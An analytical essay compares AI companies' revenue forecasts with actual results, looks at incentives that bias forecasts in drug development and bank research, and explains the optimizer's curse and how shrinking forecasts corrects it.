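Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 come from its stock-market filing. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter after growing 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

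OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from investor calls and unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relied on one unnamed source. The second-quarter figure is from KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* (2026), a Reuters story. The first-quarter figure is inferred from second-quarter growth of 18%, which 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

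OpenAI and Anthropic count cloud sales differently, but that explains only part of the gap between their revenues. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 1.4, to match Anthropic's method, gives about $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17 billion.

### Anthropic earned far more than it forecast

In early 2025, Anthropic told investors to expect $2.2 billion of revenue that year. It also forecast 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its high case, according to *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*, a Reuters story published by ThePrint. Revenue in 2025 came to about $4.6 billion, so the forecast-to-actual ratio for that year was 0.48.

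The forecasts for 2027 proved too low before the year began. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded the base case for all of 2027. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so its total for the year almost certainly passed the high case in October.

By November 2025, Anthropic had raised its revenue projections to $4.7 billion for 2025, $15.2 billion for 2026, $38.9 billion for 2027 and $70 billion for 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes the 2028 figure as the most the company hoped for, so these projections were probably optimistic by its own standards. The 2025 projection was almost exactly right, which is unsurprising because less than two months of the year remained.

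The forecast for 2026 was far too low: revenue in the first nine months was already more than double the full-year forecast. If revenue stays at October's pace through December, the total will be about $53 billion and the ratio of forecast to actual revenue will be about 0.28.

*Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported run-rate targets of $9 billion for the end of 2025 and $20 billion to $26 billion for the end of 2026. Anthropic met the 2025 target and passed the top of the 2026 range by April 2026. The ratio of the 2026 target to the October run rate is between 0.25 and 0.32.

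One event may account for most of this. You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents became good enough to sell widely around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. When revenue grows that fast, predicting when the jump will happen matters as much as predicting its size. A forecast that got the size right but put the jump one quarter late would have had a forecast-to-actual ratio of about 0.3 at the end of March.

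In a newer forecast reported by KSL, unnamed sources expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that from $81 billion would require growth of about 11% a month in November and December. Ehsan calculates that the run rate grew about 14% in October.

### OpenAI missed its targets in a year that beat its forecast

OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, in a story relayed by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*, so the target was at least 1.1 times the result. By November OpenAI had 1.2 billion. If the number grew steadily in between, it passed one billion in about May, four or five months late.

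The Journal also reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders". The Next Web pointed out that neither statement rebuts the specific claims. The targets are not public, so outsiders can't tell how large the misses were.

OpenAI's revenue for the full year nevertheless looks likely to exceed an earlier forecast. In early December, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, relayed a report that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $35 billion for 2026, some 16% more than it had previously forecast. The earlier forecast must therefore have been about $30 billion, a ratio of 0.86. (OpenAI did much worse at forecasting its use of cash, which The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*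 (2026) put about 80% above expectations.)

A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal projected about $36 billion in revenue for 2026, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That projection will be almost exactly right if fourth-quarter revenue reaches the nearly $13 billion that OpenAI expects.

A company can miss monthly targets and still beat an annual forecast if the targets were more ambitious than the forecast, or if later months made up the difference. OpenAI had a strong third quarter, in which business customers' spending doubled from the quarter before and consumer sales grew 20%, together raising growth from 18% to nearly 50%.

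OpenAI's growth then stalled. Forlini, relaying the Journal's report, writes that the company ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, 1.25 times the actual figure. In the reply Forlini quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the figures but said that advertising was "scaling rapidly", that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and that it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential.

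These reports are consistent because the $10 billion quarter ended in September, before the plateau, and $35 billion for the year is compatible with both. As in Jain and Sinha's drug study, the result depends on whether the comparison uses the original forecast or the latest one, but OpenAI's forecasts rose during the year. Its revenue beat the old forecast, although its run rate missed the newer, higher expectations.

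ChatGPT advertising, which had no sales before February 2026, may also fall short. In April, The Next Web reported a projection of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if the advertising run rate had reached its pre-holiday level of $2 billion at the start of April and been $3 billion for all of December, 2026 revenue would be only about $1.6 billion. The 2026 projection was therefore probably at least 50% too high, unless the $2.5 billion was a run rate that the article described loosely.

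### The forecasts side by side

The first table covers annual revenue. Both OpenAI results for 2026 are the company's own estimate, made with a month left in the year. The April 2025 figure of about $13 billion comes from the same leaked projections as the 2029 forecast discussed below.

| Forecast made | What it was for | Forecast | Result | Forecast-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | $2.2 billion | about $4.6 billion | 0.48 |
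| April 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | about $13 billion | about $13 billion | about 1.0 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | $4.7 billion | about $4.6 billion | 1.02 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | $15.2 billion | about $53 billion at October's pace | about 0.28 |
| Date not reported | OpenAI, 2026 | about $30 billion | about $35 billion | 0.86 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI advertising, 2026 | $2.5 billion | probably under $1.6 billion | above 1.5 |
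| July 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | about $36 billion | about $35 billion | 1.03 |

The second table covers run rates and users.

| Forecast made | What it was for | Forecast | Result | Forecast-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, end of 2025 (survey median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| February 2025 | The same three companies (nine forecasters) | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.60 |
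| Date not reported | ChatGPT weekly users, end of 2025 | 1 billion | 900 million by February 2026 | at least 1.1 |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | about $20 billion | about 1.0 |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | about $9 billion | about 1.0 |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic, end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion on October 31 | 0.25–0.32 |
| 2026, month not reported | OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $62 billion | about $50 billion | 1.25 |

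### Outside forecasters were too low as well

The first two rows of the run-rate table come from people outside the companies. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

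Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They also predicted technical progress fairly well, and their median forecasts for two difficult AI tests, one in machine-learning research and the other in mathematics, were almost exactly right. But predicting how good the models would become did not enable them to predict how much customers would pay.

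Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to underestimated growth, because tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. But the median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. If respondents multiplied the number they were given, the outdated figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimated growth by a factor of 1.40, so the two errors contributed about equally.

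Some respondents may also have predicted full-year revenue instead of the run rate the question asked for. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant a run rate and two clearly meant the full year, but the other 22 were vague.

In February 2025, a smaller group of nine on the forecasting site Metaculus answered nearly the same question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their median was $18.2 billion, and they put the middle half of their probability between $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion. The result was above that range, which should happen a quarter of the time if forecasts are well calibrated.

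Stock analysts have no comparable record because they had no company accounts to work from until the autumn of 2026. The evidence that outsiders forecast too low therefore comes from amateurs and researchers and covers only 2025.

### Bias, spread or customers changing suppliers

No single correction would fix all the forecasts, because the errors vary widely, even between two companies selling similar products in the same year. Dividing by 0.28 would have been right for Anthropic's forecast for 2026, but it would have turned OpenAI's $36 billion for the same year into almost $130 billion.

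The errors depended partly on how far ahead the forecasts were made. Forecasts made in the last few months of a period were mostly close, while the large underestimates were all made about a year or more ahead. In Jain and Sinha's study, by contrast, drug forecasts made further ahead were too high.

AI revenue growth sped up during the years these forecasts covered, which probably explains the difference. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to You and Bye, was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion a year after that. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion, a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 in a full year. Forecasters who expected growth to slow, as it usually does in large companies, forecast too little revenue each time.

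That may not last. Extending the August pace would have given a forecast of about $174 billion for three months later. The two companies' latest run rates add up to about $131 billion, so the ratio of forecast to actual would have been about 1.3. This figure is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the companies count revenue differently. Even so, a method that would have been too cautious in 2025 would have been too optimistic by the autumn of 2026.

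Customers moving from one company to the other could also explain the misses in both directions, but only in part. Switching alone would make OpenAI's shortfall roughly match Anthropic's surplus. OpenAI's earlier forecast for 2026 and Anthropic's forecast from November 2025 add up to about $45 billion, but the two companies are together on course for about $88 billion.

The same is true of run rates. Anthropic's run rate in October was at least $55 billion above the year-end target it had set a year before, while OpenAI's in November was about $12 billion below what it had expected. Even if OpenAI's entire shortfall went to Anthropic, it would account for less than a quarter of Anthropic's surplus. Most of that surplus must have been new spending on AI or spending taken from other suppliers.

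Customer switching is a much better explanation of OpenAI's misses. In October, while OpenAI's run rate was flat, Anthropic's rose by about $10 billion. The Journal also reported that in early 2026 OpenAI was losing business to Anthropic and, among consumers, to Google. But the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, with no sign of one gaining at the other's expense. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) also links Anthropic's own slowdown to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

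Owning shares in both companies would have protected an investor against customers moving between them. But the errors in the 2026 forecasts didn't cancel, because both companies' original forecasts were too low. Errors also won't cancel if demand for AI as a whole falls short.

### How little the record can settle

The fourteen ratios contain far fewer than fourteen separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic's low ratios for 2026 measure the same surprise, once in revenue and once in run rate, and the two outside forecasts are answers to nearly the same question. Together, the ratios roughly show that Anthropic greatly outperformed expectations two years in a row, and that OpenAI did somewhat better than its early forecast for 2026 and then fell short of higher expectations.

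OpenAI and Anthropic are also the winners so far. You and Bye note that every other company devoted to developing AI models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Those companies presumably showed investors projections too, and including those projections might make the record look less cautious. The drug studies have the same problem because they leave out medicines that never reached the market.

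Most of the forecasts also reached the public through leaks. Reporters are more likely to hear about an internal target when a company misses it, and the target may have been set to motivate staff rather than to predict results. OpenAI's missed targets are therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting than Anthropic's underestimates, which the company gave to investors.

The longest-range forecasts, which matter most for spending, have not come due.

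| Year | Company | Revenue forecast, and when it was made or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Anthropic | $12 billion base case and $34.5 billion high case (early 2025); $38.9 billion (November 2025) |
| 2027 | OpenAI | $105 billion (December 2026) |
| 2028 | Anthropic | $70 billion (November 2025) |
| 2028 | OpenAI | at least $100 billion (November 2025) |
| 2029 | OpenAI | $125–129 billion (April 2025) |
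| 2030 | OpenAI | $200 billion (November 2025); $280 billion (April 2026); $350 billion (July 2026) |

Anthropic's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are below its current run rate, so they will be too high only if its revenue falls.

When OpenAI's forecast of $129 billion in revenue for 2029 leaked, Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called it "fantasy". It required revenue to more than double every year for five years, and none of Google, Facebook or Apple had come close to that in their fastest periods. Two years into those five, revenue has risen from under $4 billion to about $35 billion, and growth of about 55% a year would now be enough to meet the forecast. The forecast now looks far more plausible, although OpenAI could still miss it.

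OpenAI kept raising its forecast of 2030 revenue, from $200 billion to $350 billion in about eight months, a period that included the missed sales targets of early 2026. If revenue in 2030 turns out to be $200 billion, the ratio of forecast to actual revenue will be 1 for the first forecast and 1.75 for the last.

The first real test is 2027, when OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion, according to trend.at's *OpenAI* (2026), an Austrian news agency report. Starting from a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow about 11% every month of the year to reach that total, and its run rate would be about $175 billion by December. It grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but hardly at all in the next two months.

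## What forecasters gain from a high number

A high sales forecast often benefits the people who make it. It can win a project team its budget or help a small company survive another year. That incentive would explain why most of the forecasts that sponsors gave payers in Austria and Wales were too high. It explains much less about the errors of forecasters who had nothing to sell, and it can't explain why Anthropic's forecasts proved far too low, since the company was raising money when it gave them to investors.

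### How teams push a forecast up

A drug company usually has more projects than it can pay for, so teams compete for the development budget, and forecast peak sales are a large part of each team's case. Suppose a company stops every drug with forecast peak sales below $1 billion. The invented drug from the worked example, at $900 million, would be stopped. But if its team raises the share of patients diagnosed from 75% to 78%, the share treated from 80% to 83% and the share eligible from 50% to 52%, the forecast becomes $1.01 billion. Nobody in the company could show that any of the new figures is wrong.

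Managers who suspect that forecasts are inflated can't easily correct for it. If they cut every forecast by a third, a team that honestly expects $1.2 billion sees its forecast drop to $800 million and loses its project. Teams that see this happen learn to submit higher forecasts.

The penalty for a wrong forecast is small and comes late, if it comes at all. A drug in early trials may be more than ten years from its peak sales, and by then most of the team will have changed jobs. Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market, so nobody compares their forecasts with sales.

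A company with only one drug has no rival teams, but it needs to raise money from investors or sell itself to a larger company, and both base their price on the forecast. Buyers often make part of the price depend on later approval or sales, which reduces what the seller can gain by exaggerating.

### Deliberate overstatement and sincere optimism

A forecaster who raises the diagnosis rate to save a project may know that the new figure is too high, or may believe it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the best-known account of sincere over-optimism. People who plan a project tend to take an "inside view", thinking through the steps of their own plan without asking how similar projects turned out.

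Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum. In estimates made for one another, the members predicted that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert, knew that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but ignored this when making an estimate. The team took eight years.

If a company's teams are exaggerating on purpose, it can ask someone with no stake in the project for a forecast instead. But if they sincerely believe their numbers, an outsider who uses the same method may make the same mistake. Deliberate overstatement should be greatest where a high number helps the forecaster and nobody can check it soon, while sincere optimism should also affect people with nothing to gain.

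### Small companies that kept weak drugs going

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. Established companies sponsored 139. The other 96 belonged to early-stage companies, which had revenue below $30 million, no drug on the market and often only one in trials. In cancer, Phase I is a small trial that mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III is much larger and more expensive.

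| | Established companies | All early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumors shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that went on to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple rule. A company should start Phase II only if

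*chance of success × value if the drug succeeds − cost of the trial ≥ value of stopping now*

Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million and the company could sell the unfinished drug for $5 million. The trial is worth running if the chance of success is at least 15%. A manager who would lose their job if the project ended might value continuing it at an extra $10 million, and would then run the trial at a 10% chance. In an established company, the executives who decide can move the money to another drug, so they have less reason to favor any one project.

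Guedj and Scharfstein note that the extra $10 million could equally reflect a manager's self-interest or over-optimism about the drug. They also observed decisions rather than forecasts.

Starting too many trials can't fully explain the early-stage companies' higher failure rate in Phase II. If both groups had begun with equally good drugs, the early-stage companies would have had more failures in Phase II, but just as large a share of all their drugs should have got through it. Within these time limits, 22 of the established companies' 139 drugs reached Phase III (16%), against 8 of the early-stage companies' 96 (8%). The early-stage companies probably had weaker drugs from the start or were worse at running trials. They don't seem to have been accepting a higher risk of failure for a chance at bigger markets, because the seven drugs they brought to market sold an average of $12.7 million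 in the first year, against $99.7 million for established companies' drugs.

The split by cash is more informative. Early-stage companies with plenty of cash ran 31 of the Phase II trials, and one of those led to Phase III. Companies with less cash ran the other 28, and seven led to Phase III. The companies that could do without new investors made worse choices. A company that has to raise money for its next trial has a reason to exaggerate, but it also has to convince investors who can refuse.

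### Analysts whose banks sell the shares

When a listed company sells new shares, it pays banks, called underwriters, to find buyers. The same banks employ analysts who publish forecasts about the company. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, tested whether those analysts treated clients more favorably. They studied share sales by listed American companies from 1989 to 1994. They paired the last report by the lead underwriter's analyst before each sale with one on the same company by an analyst at an unconnected bank, usually within 60 days.

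| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unconnected analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings this year, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Forecast earnings next year, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast earnings growth per year over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Recommendations to buy | 80% | 61% |
| Recommendations to sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The forecasts for the next two years were practically the same, and the difference in five-year growth would make earnings at the end of the period only about 2% higher. Most drug forecasts are off by far more. Only the recommendations clearly differed, and results never plainly prove a recommendation wrong, because analysts often don't state the return or the period they have in mind.

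Lin and McNichols point out that companies may hire the bank whose analyst already likes them most, so this doesn't prove that the underwriters' analysts were making their views sound more favorable than they were. The lead underwriters' analysts were more favorable even three years before the sale, and the gap was widest from 18 months before it to six months after, which fits both explanations. Investors seem to have suspected some exaggeration. When an underwriter's analyst said to hold a stock, its price fell further than after the same advice from an unconnected analyst, as if investors took "hold" to mean "sell".

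Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, distinguished sincere from deliberate optimism by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Small investors act on recommendations but not on earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a stock should be too positive in both, while one who wants to influence small investors can recommend the stock and keep the forecast realistic. They found analysts who persistently did the latter. So some of the optimism is deliberate, but it appears more in recommendations than in forecasts.

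The effect may be stronger when a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). The JOBS Act, a 2012 American law, allowed certain analysts to play a larger role in preparing IPOs. *The consequences to analyst involvement in the IPO process*, by Michael Dambra and others, reports that those analysts then became more optimistic and less accurate. Investors who bought after these analysts' first reports lost over 3% by the company's next earnings release, while the banks and the companies selling shares appeared to gain. The sample included more than 1,000 IPOs from 2004 to 2014, according to UB School of Management's *Investors lose, insiders win when IPOs involve analysts*.

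### Forecasters with nothing to sell

People who only pay for drugs also make high forecasts, which suggests that a wish for high sales is not the main cause. The Dutch payers' estimate for hepatitis C drugs was far too high, and so were most of the American estimates that Broder and colleagues collected, some of which came from a nonprofit. These forecasters may still not have been neutral, because a payer that expects an enormous bill can use it to argue for a larger budget, a lower price or tighter rules on who gets the drug.

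Stockholm's health region provides a better test, because it forecasts spending on all drugs, old and new, to plan its own budget. Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure*, checked about ten years of these forecasts. At the start of each year, the region extends the last four years' trend for each group of drugs, and experts adjust the result for expected events such as new drugs and expiring patents. Each report covers that year and the next.

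Linnér and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in spending across 106 groups of drugs. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the two moved together one for one. The coefficient was 1.03 for current-year forecasts and 0.24 for next-year forecasts. The current-year forecasts accounted for 58% of the variation in actual changes, and the next-year forecasts for only 5%. For total spending, where errors in different groups can cancel, the coefficient fell less, from 0.83 to 0.48, but with so few years of data the drop could be due to chance. Linnér and colleagues were surprised by how quickly accuracy fell, and concluded that forecasting more than two years ahead added nothing.

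For twelve groups of drugs, the current-year forecast missed by more than 25 million kronor (about €2.3 million) at least once. Seven of these forecasts were too high, by a total of 295 million kronor, and five were too low, by a total of 310 million, so the errors nearly cancel. The largest miss by far was for antiviral drugs in 2014, when patients started taking the new hepatitis C drugs much faster than the region expected.

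Stockholm's forecasts, with their large errors and hardly any bias, might be what forecasting without a motive looks like. But most of the region's drug spending is on drugs that have been sold for years, so its record doesn't show how well a neutral forecaster would predict sales of a new drug. One example suggests that neutral forecasters can be too hopeful about new drugs as well. The region expected spending on multiple sclerosis to rise as several new drugs arrived, but only two caught on, and doctors increasingly prescribed rituximab, an existing drug not approved for the disease.

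### Which way the Austrian applicants' incentive ran

Austrian sponsors' sales forecasts were typically a third too high, which salesmanship doesn't seem to explain. Sponsors were asking the public insurers to pay for their drugs, and a high sales forecast meant a high expected cost for the insurers. Kossmeier and colleagues point to several countries where high cost estimates went together with tighter limits on which patients could have a drug. A sponsor trying to influence the insurers should therefore have forecast too low.

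Some companies may have submitted low forecasts on purpose. A minority of the Austrian forecasts were far too low, and Kossmeier and colleagues mention that companies might submit low numbers to "game" the system. This could also explain the low Bulgarian forecasts, although there are other explanations for them.

A high forecast can help an applicant under other rules. South Korea has price-volume agreements, under which the price falls if sales run well above the forecast, so a company does better to forecast high. Sponsors could also keep their forecasts high to match what they tell investors. Without such incentives, the simplest explanation of the Austrian result is that the sponsors believed their forecasts. A company that has spent years developing a drug may well expect doctors to adopt it quickly.

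### Who gains from a high AI forecast

An AI company raising money gains directly from a high forecast. If investors think it is worth $100 billion, it has to give up 10% of its shares to raise $10 billion. If a higher forecast persuades them that it is worth $200 billion, it gives up 5%. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee, writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic took in $110.8 billion of financing in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, as its valuation rose, its convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) and similar instruments became worth $72.4 billion more. Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss, but the holders gained it, at least on paper. Much of the rise must reflect Anthropic's actual growth, but early investors clearly have little reason to question an optimistic forecast.

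The drug evidence suggests looking at how easily a company can raise money. In Guedj and Scharfstein's data, the small companies with plenty of cash were the ones that kept developing the weakest drugs. Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic has billions of dollars in revenue and those companies had almost none. It would better fit AI developers that have raised a lot of money and sold very little.

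Some of the investors are also suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Google, another shareholder, also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of the company's shares as mainly "strategic business partners". They can't vote, but otherwise have the same rights as ordinary shareholders, so they gain just as much when the price goes up.

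When a supplier owns shares in its customer, a high forecast justifies larger orders and raises the value of those shares. If the forecast is wrong, the customer may be unable to pay when its shares are worth least. Such suppliers therefore have good reason to check a customer's forecast in private, even if they are happy for the public to believe a high one.

These deals can also mislead people who treat chipmakers' sales as evidence of demand for AI. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no user of AI has paid anything. The AI company's own revenue doesn't change, so these deals can't explain why Anthropic beat its forecasts. They also can't fund most of what AI companies have promised to buy. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion, more than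 five times the $141.1 billion it has raised from all its investors.

Banks have the same conflict of interest in AI as elsewhere. Goldman Sachs is a lead underwriter of Anthropic's IPO. While Anthropic was marketing the shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Goldman's analysts forecast revenue of about $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Reaching that from about $53 billion in 2026 would take growth of roughly 90% a year. The valuation is 26 times the 2026 figure but only twice the 2030 figure, so investors have to believe something like the forecast to think the price reasonable.

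Goldman's conflict of interest doesn't show that its number is too high. If its analysts were as biased as the underwriters' analysts in Lin and McNichols's sample, the bias would account for only about $15 billion of the $685 billion. The bias could be larger for an IPO, and analysts have much more room to be optimistic about a company whose revenue grew more than tenfold in a year. A comparison with unconnected banks would help, but Parekh counts 22 banks in the deal, so few large banks can be unconnected. Goldman also had the leading role in OpenAI's planned listing, which gives it another reason to keep AI companies happy.

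The rules that separate analysts from bankers have recently become looser. In the early 2000s, regulators accused banks of publishing flattering research to win business. A settlement with twelve investment banks imposed a barrier to communication between analysts and bankers, among other restrictions, according to *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, a notice from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator. The banks later argued that other rules made the restrictions unnecessary, and in December 2025 the SEC agreed to ease them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). A court has approved the change. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still has a rule on analysts' conflicts of interest.

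### Reasons to forecast low

A company about to sell shares to the public has strong reasons not to publish optimistic forecasts. American law makes it liable for misleading statements in its offering documents, and the legal protection that listed companies have for their forecasts does not cover IPOs. When Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing, it added little except that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares. The same caution would explain why its full filing contains no forecast.

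Investors still want a forecast for 2030 despite this caution, and they get one from the underwriters' analysts. The law may therefore only move the optimistic forecast from the company to its banks.

Once a company has listed, it also gains from forecasts it can beat. Investors usually reward a company whose quarterly results exceed the consensus forecast and punish one that falls short, so managers like analysts to expect slightly too little. This applies mainly to the next few quarters, since longer-range forecasts won't be tested for years. That may be why the underwriters' analysts in Lin and McNichols's study forecast no higher earnings for the current year than other analysts did, but slightly higher five-year growth. Analysts could likewise publish cautious forecasts for a listed AI company's next quarter and very high ones for the end of the decade.

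Private companies can benefit from a low forecast too. A company whose revenue is double its forecast can raise its next funding round at a much higher valuation, and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than double what it had forecast early that year. We can't tell from the numbers whether Anthropic was cautious on purpose or was surprised, because the forecast would be the same either way.

Anthropic's warning that its growth will slow is weak evidence of what its managers privately think. Disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to sue over it, and risk factors take up 94 of the filing's 335 pages. The warning is also consistent with Goldman's forecast, because Anthropic's revenue is on course to rise more than elevenfold in 2026, and growth of 90% a year would be a sharp slowdown from that.

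## Why the projects that get chosen tend to disappoint

When a company picks projects by their sales forecasts, the chosen projects usually sell less than forecast, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. This happens because a project is more likely to be picked if its forecast is too high by chance. The shortfall can look as if forecasters deliberately overstated sales.

### The optimizer's curse

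Suppose a company has ten drugs in development, and each would sell $100 million a year at its peak. The errors in its sales forecasts average zero and have a standard deviation of $40 million, so about two-thirds of the forecasts are within $40 million of the truth. A typical set of forecasts, in millions of dollars, would be 38, 60, 74, 85, 95, 105, 115, 126, 140 and 162. They average 100, so they have no overall bias. But the company can afford to develop only one drug. It picks the one with the highest forecast, 162, which then sells 100, or 62 less than expected.

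James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University gave this problem its name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It also occurs when the drugs differ in quality. The forecast for the truly best drug is right on average. The forecast the company acts on is at least as high as that one, because it is the highest of all, and the drug the company picks can't sell more than the best drug. So, on average,

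*forecast for the chosen drug ≥ true sales of the best drug ≥ true sales of the chosen drug*

The chosen drug's forecast matches its sales on average only if the highest forecast always belongs to the best drug. Otherwise the company should expect a shortfall, which grows with the number of candidates. In the table, the error is still $40 million, and every drug would actually sell $100 million.

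| Number of candidates | Average of the highest forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $123 million | $23 million |
| 3 | $134 million | $34 million |
| 5 | $147 million | $47 million |
| 10 | $162 million | $62 million |
| 30 | $182 million | $82 million |

The shortfall is smaller when some candidates are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were equal steps apart. When the options were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error. With steps of one standard deviation, the average shortfall was 0.54, and the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. With steps of three, the shortfall was only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for steps of one standard deviation, which Smith and Winkler corrected to 0.54 in 2007.

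Owning many projects doesn't remove the effect. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes someone who makes a series of choices between two options and then adds up the estimates for the winners. Suppose a drug company works on ten diseases, has two equally good candidates for each, and always develops the one with the higher forecast. Each winner's forecast averages $123 million, so the company expects about $1.23 billion in total but sells $1 billion. Random errors cancel across a portfolio, but the errors in the winning forecasts are too high on average, so they add up. Gelman stresses that the choices are sound. The company's mistake is to expect sales as high as the winning forecasts.

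When forecasts influence which projects get chosen, the chosen projects tend to fall short of their forecasts, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved this in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. A company that reacts to the disappointment by demanding higher forecasts makes the gap wider. The paper also measured the effect on 461 road and rail projects considered for Sweden's national plan. It treated each project's official costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the estimated benefits of the chosen projects were about 15% too high. At 50%, they were about 30% too high. Even with large errors, the chosen projects were much better on average than a random draw.

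### Shrinking the forecast

The remedy is to move each forecast toward the average of its group, by an amount that depends on how much of the difference between forecasts is real:

*corrected forecast = average + k × (forecast − average)*

*k = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)*

If all ten drugs would really sell $100 million, the true values have no variance, *k* is zero and every forecast becomes $100 million. Now suppose that true sales average $100 million with a standard deviation of $30 million, while the errors still have a standard deviation of $40 million. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so *k* is 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600), or 0.36. The highest of ten forecasts averages $177 million, and the correction lowers it to $128 million, which is what the chosen drug sells on average.

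Without the correction, the forecast-to-actual ratio is about 1.4, close to the median of 1.33 that Kossmeier and colleagues found for Austrian sponsors. I invented the inputs, so the match means little, but an effect of that size doesn't require extreme assumptions.

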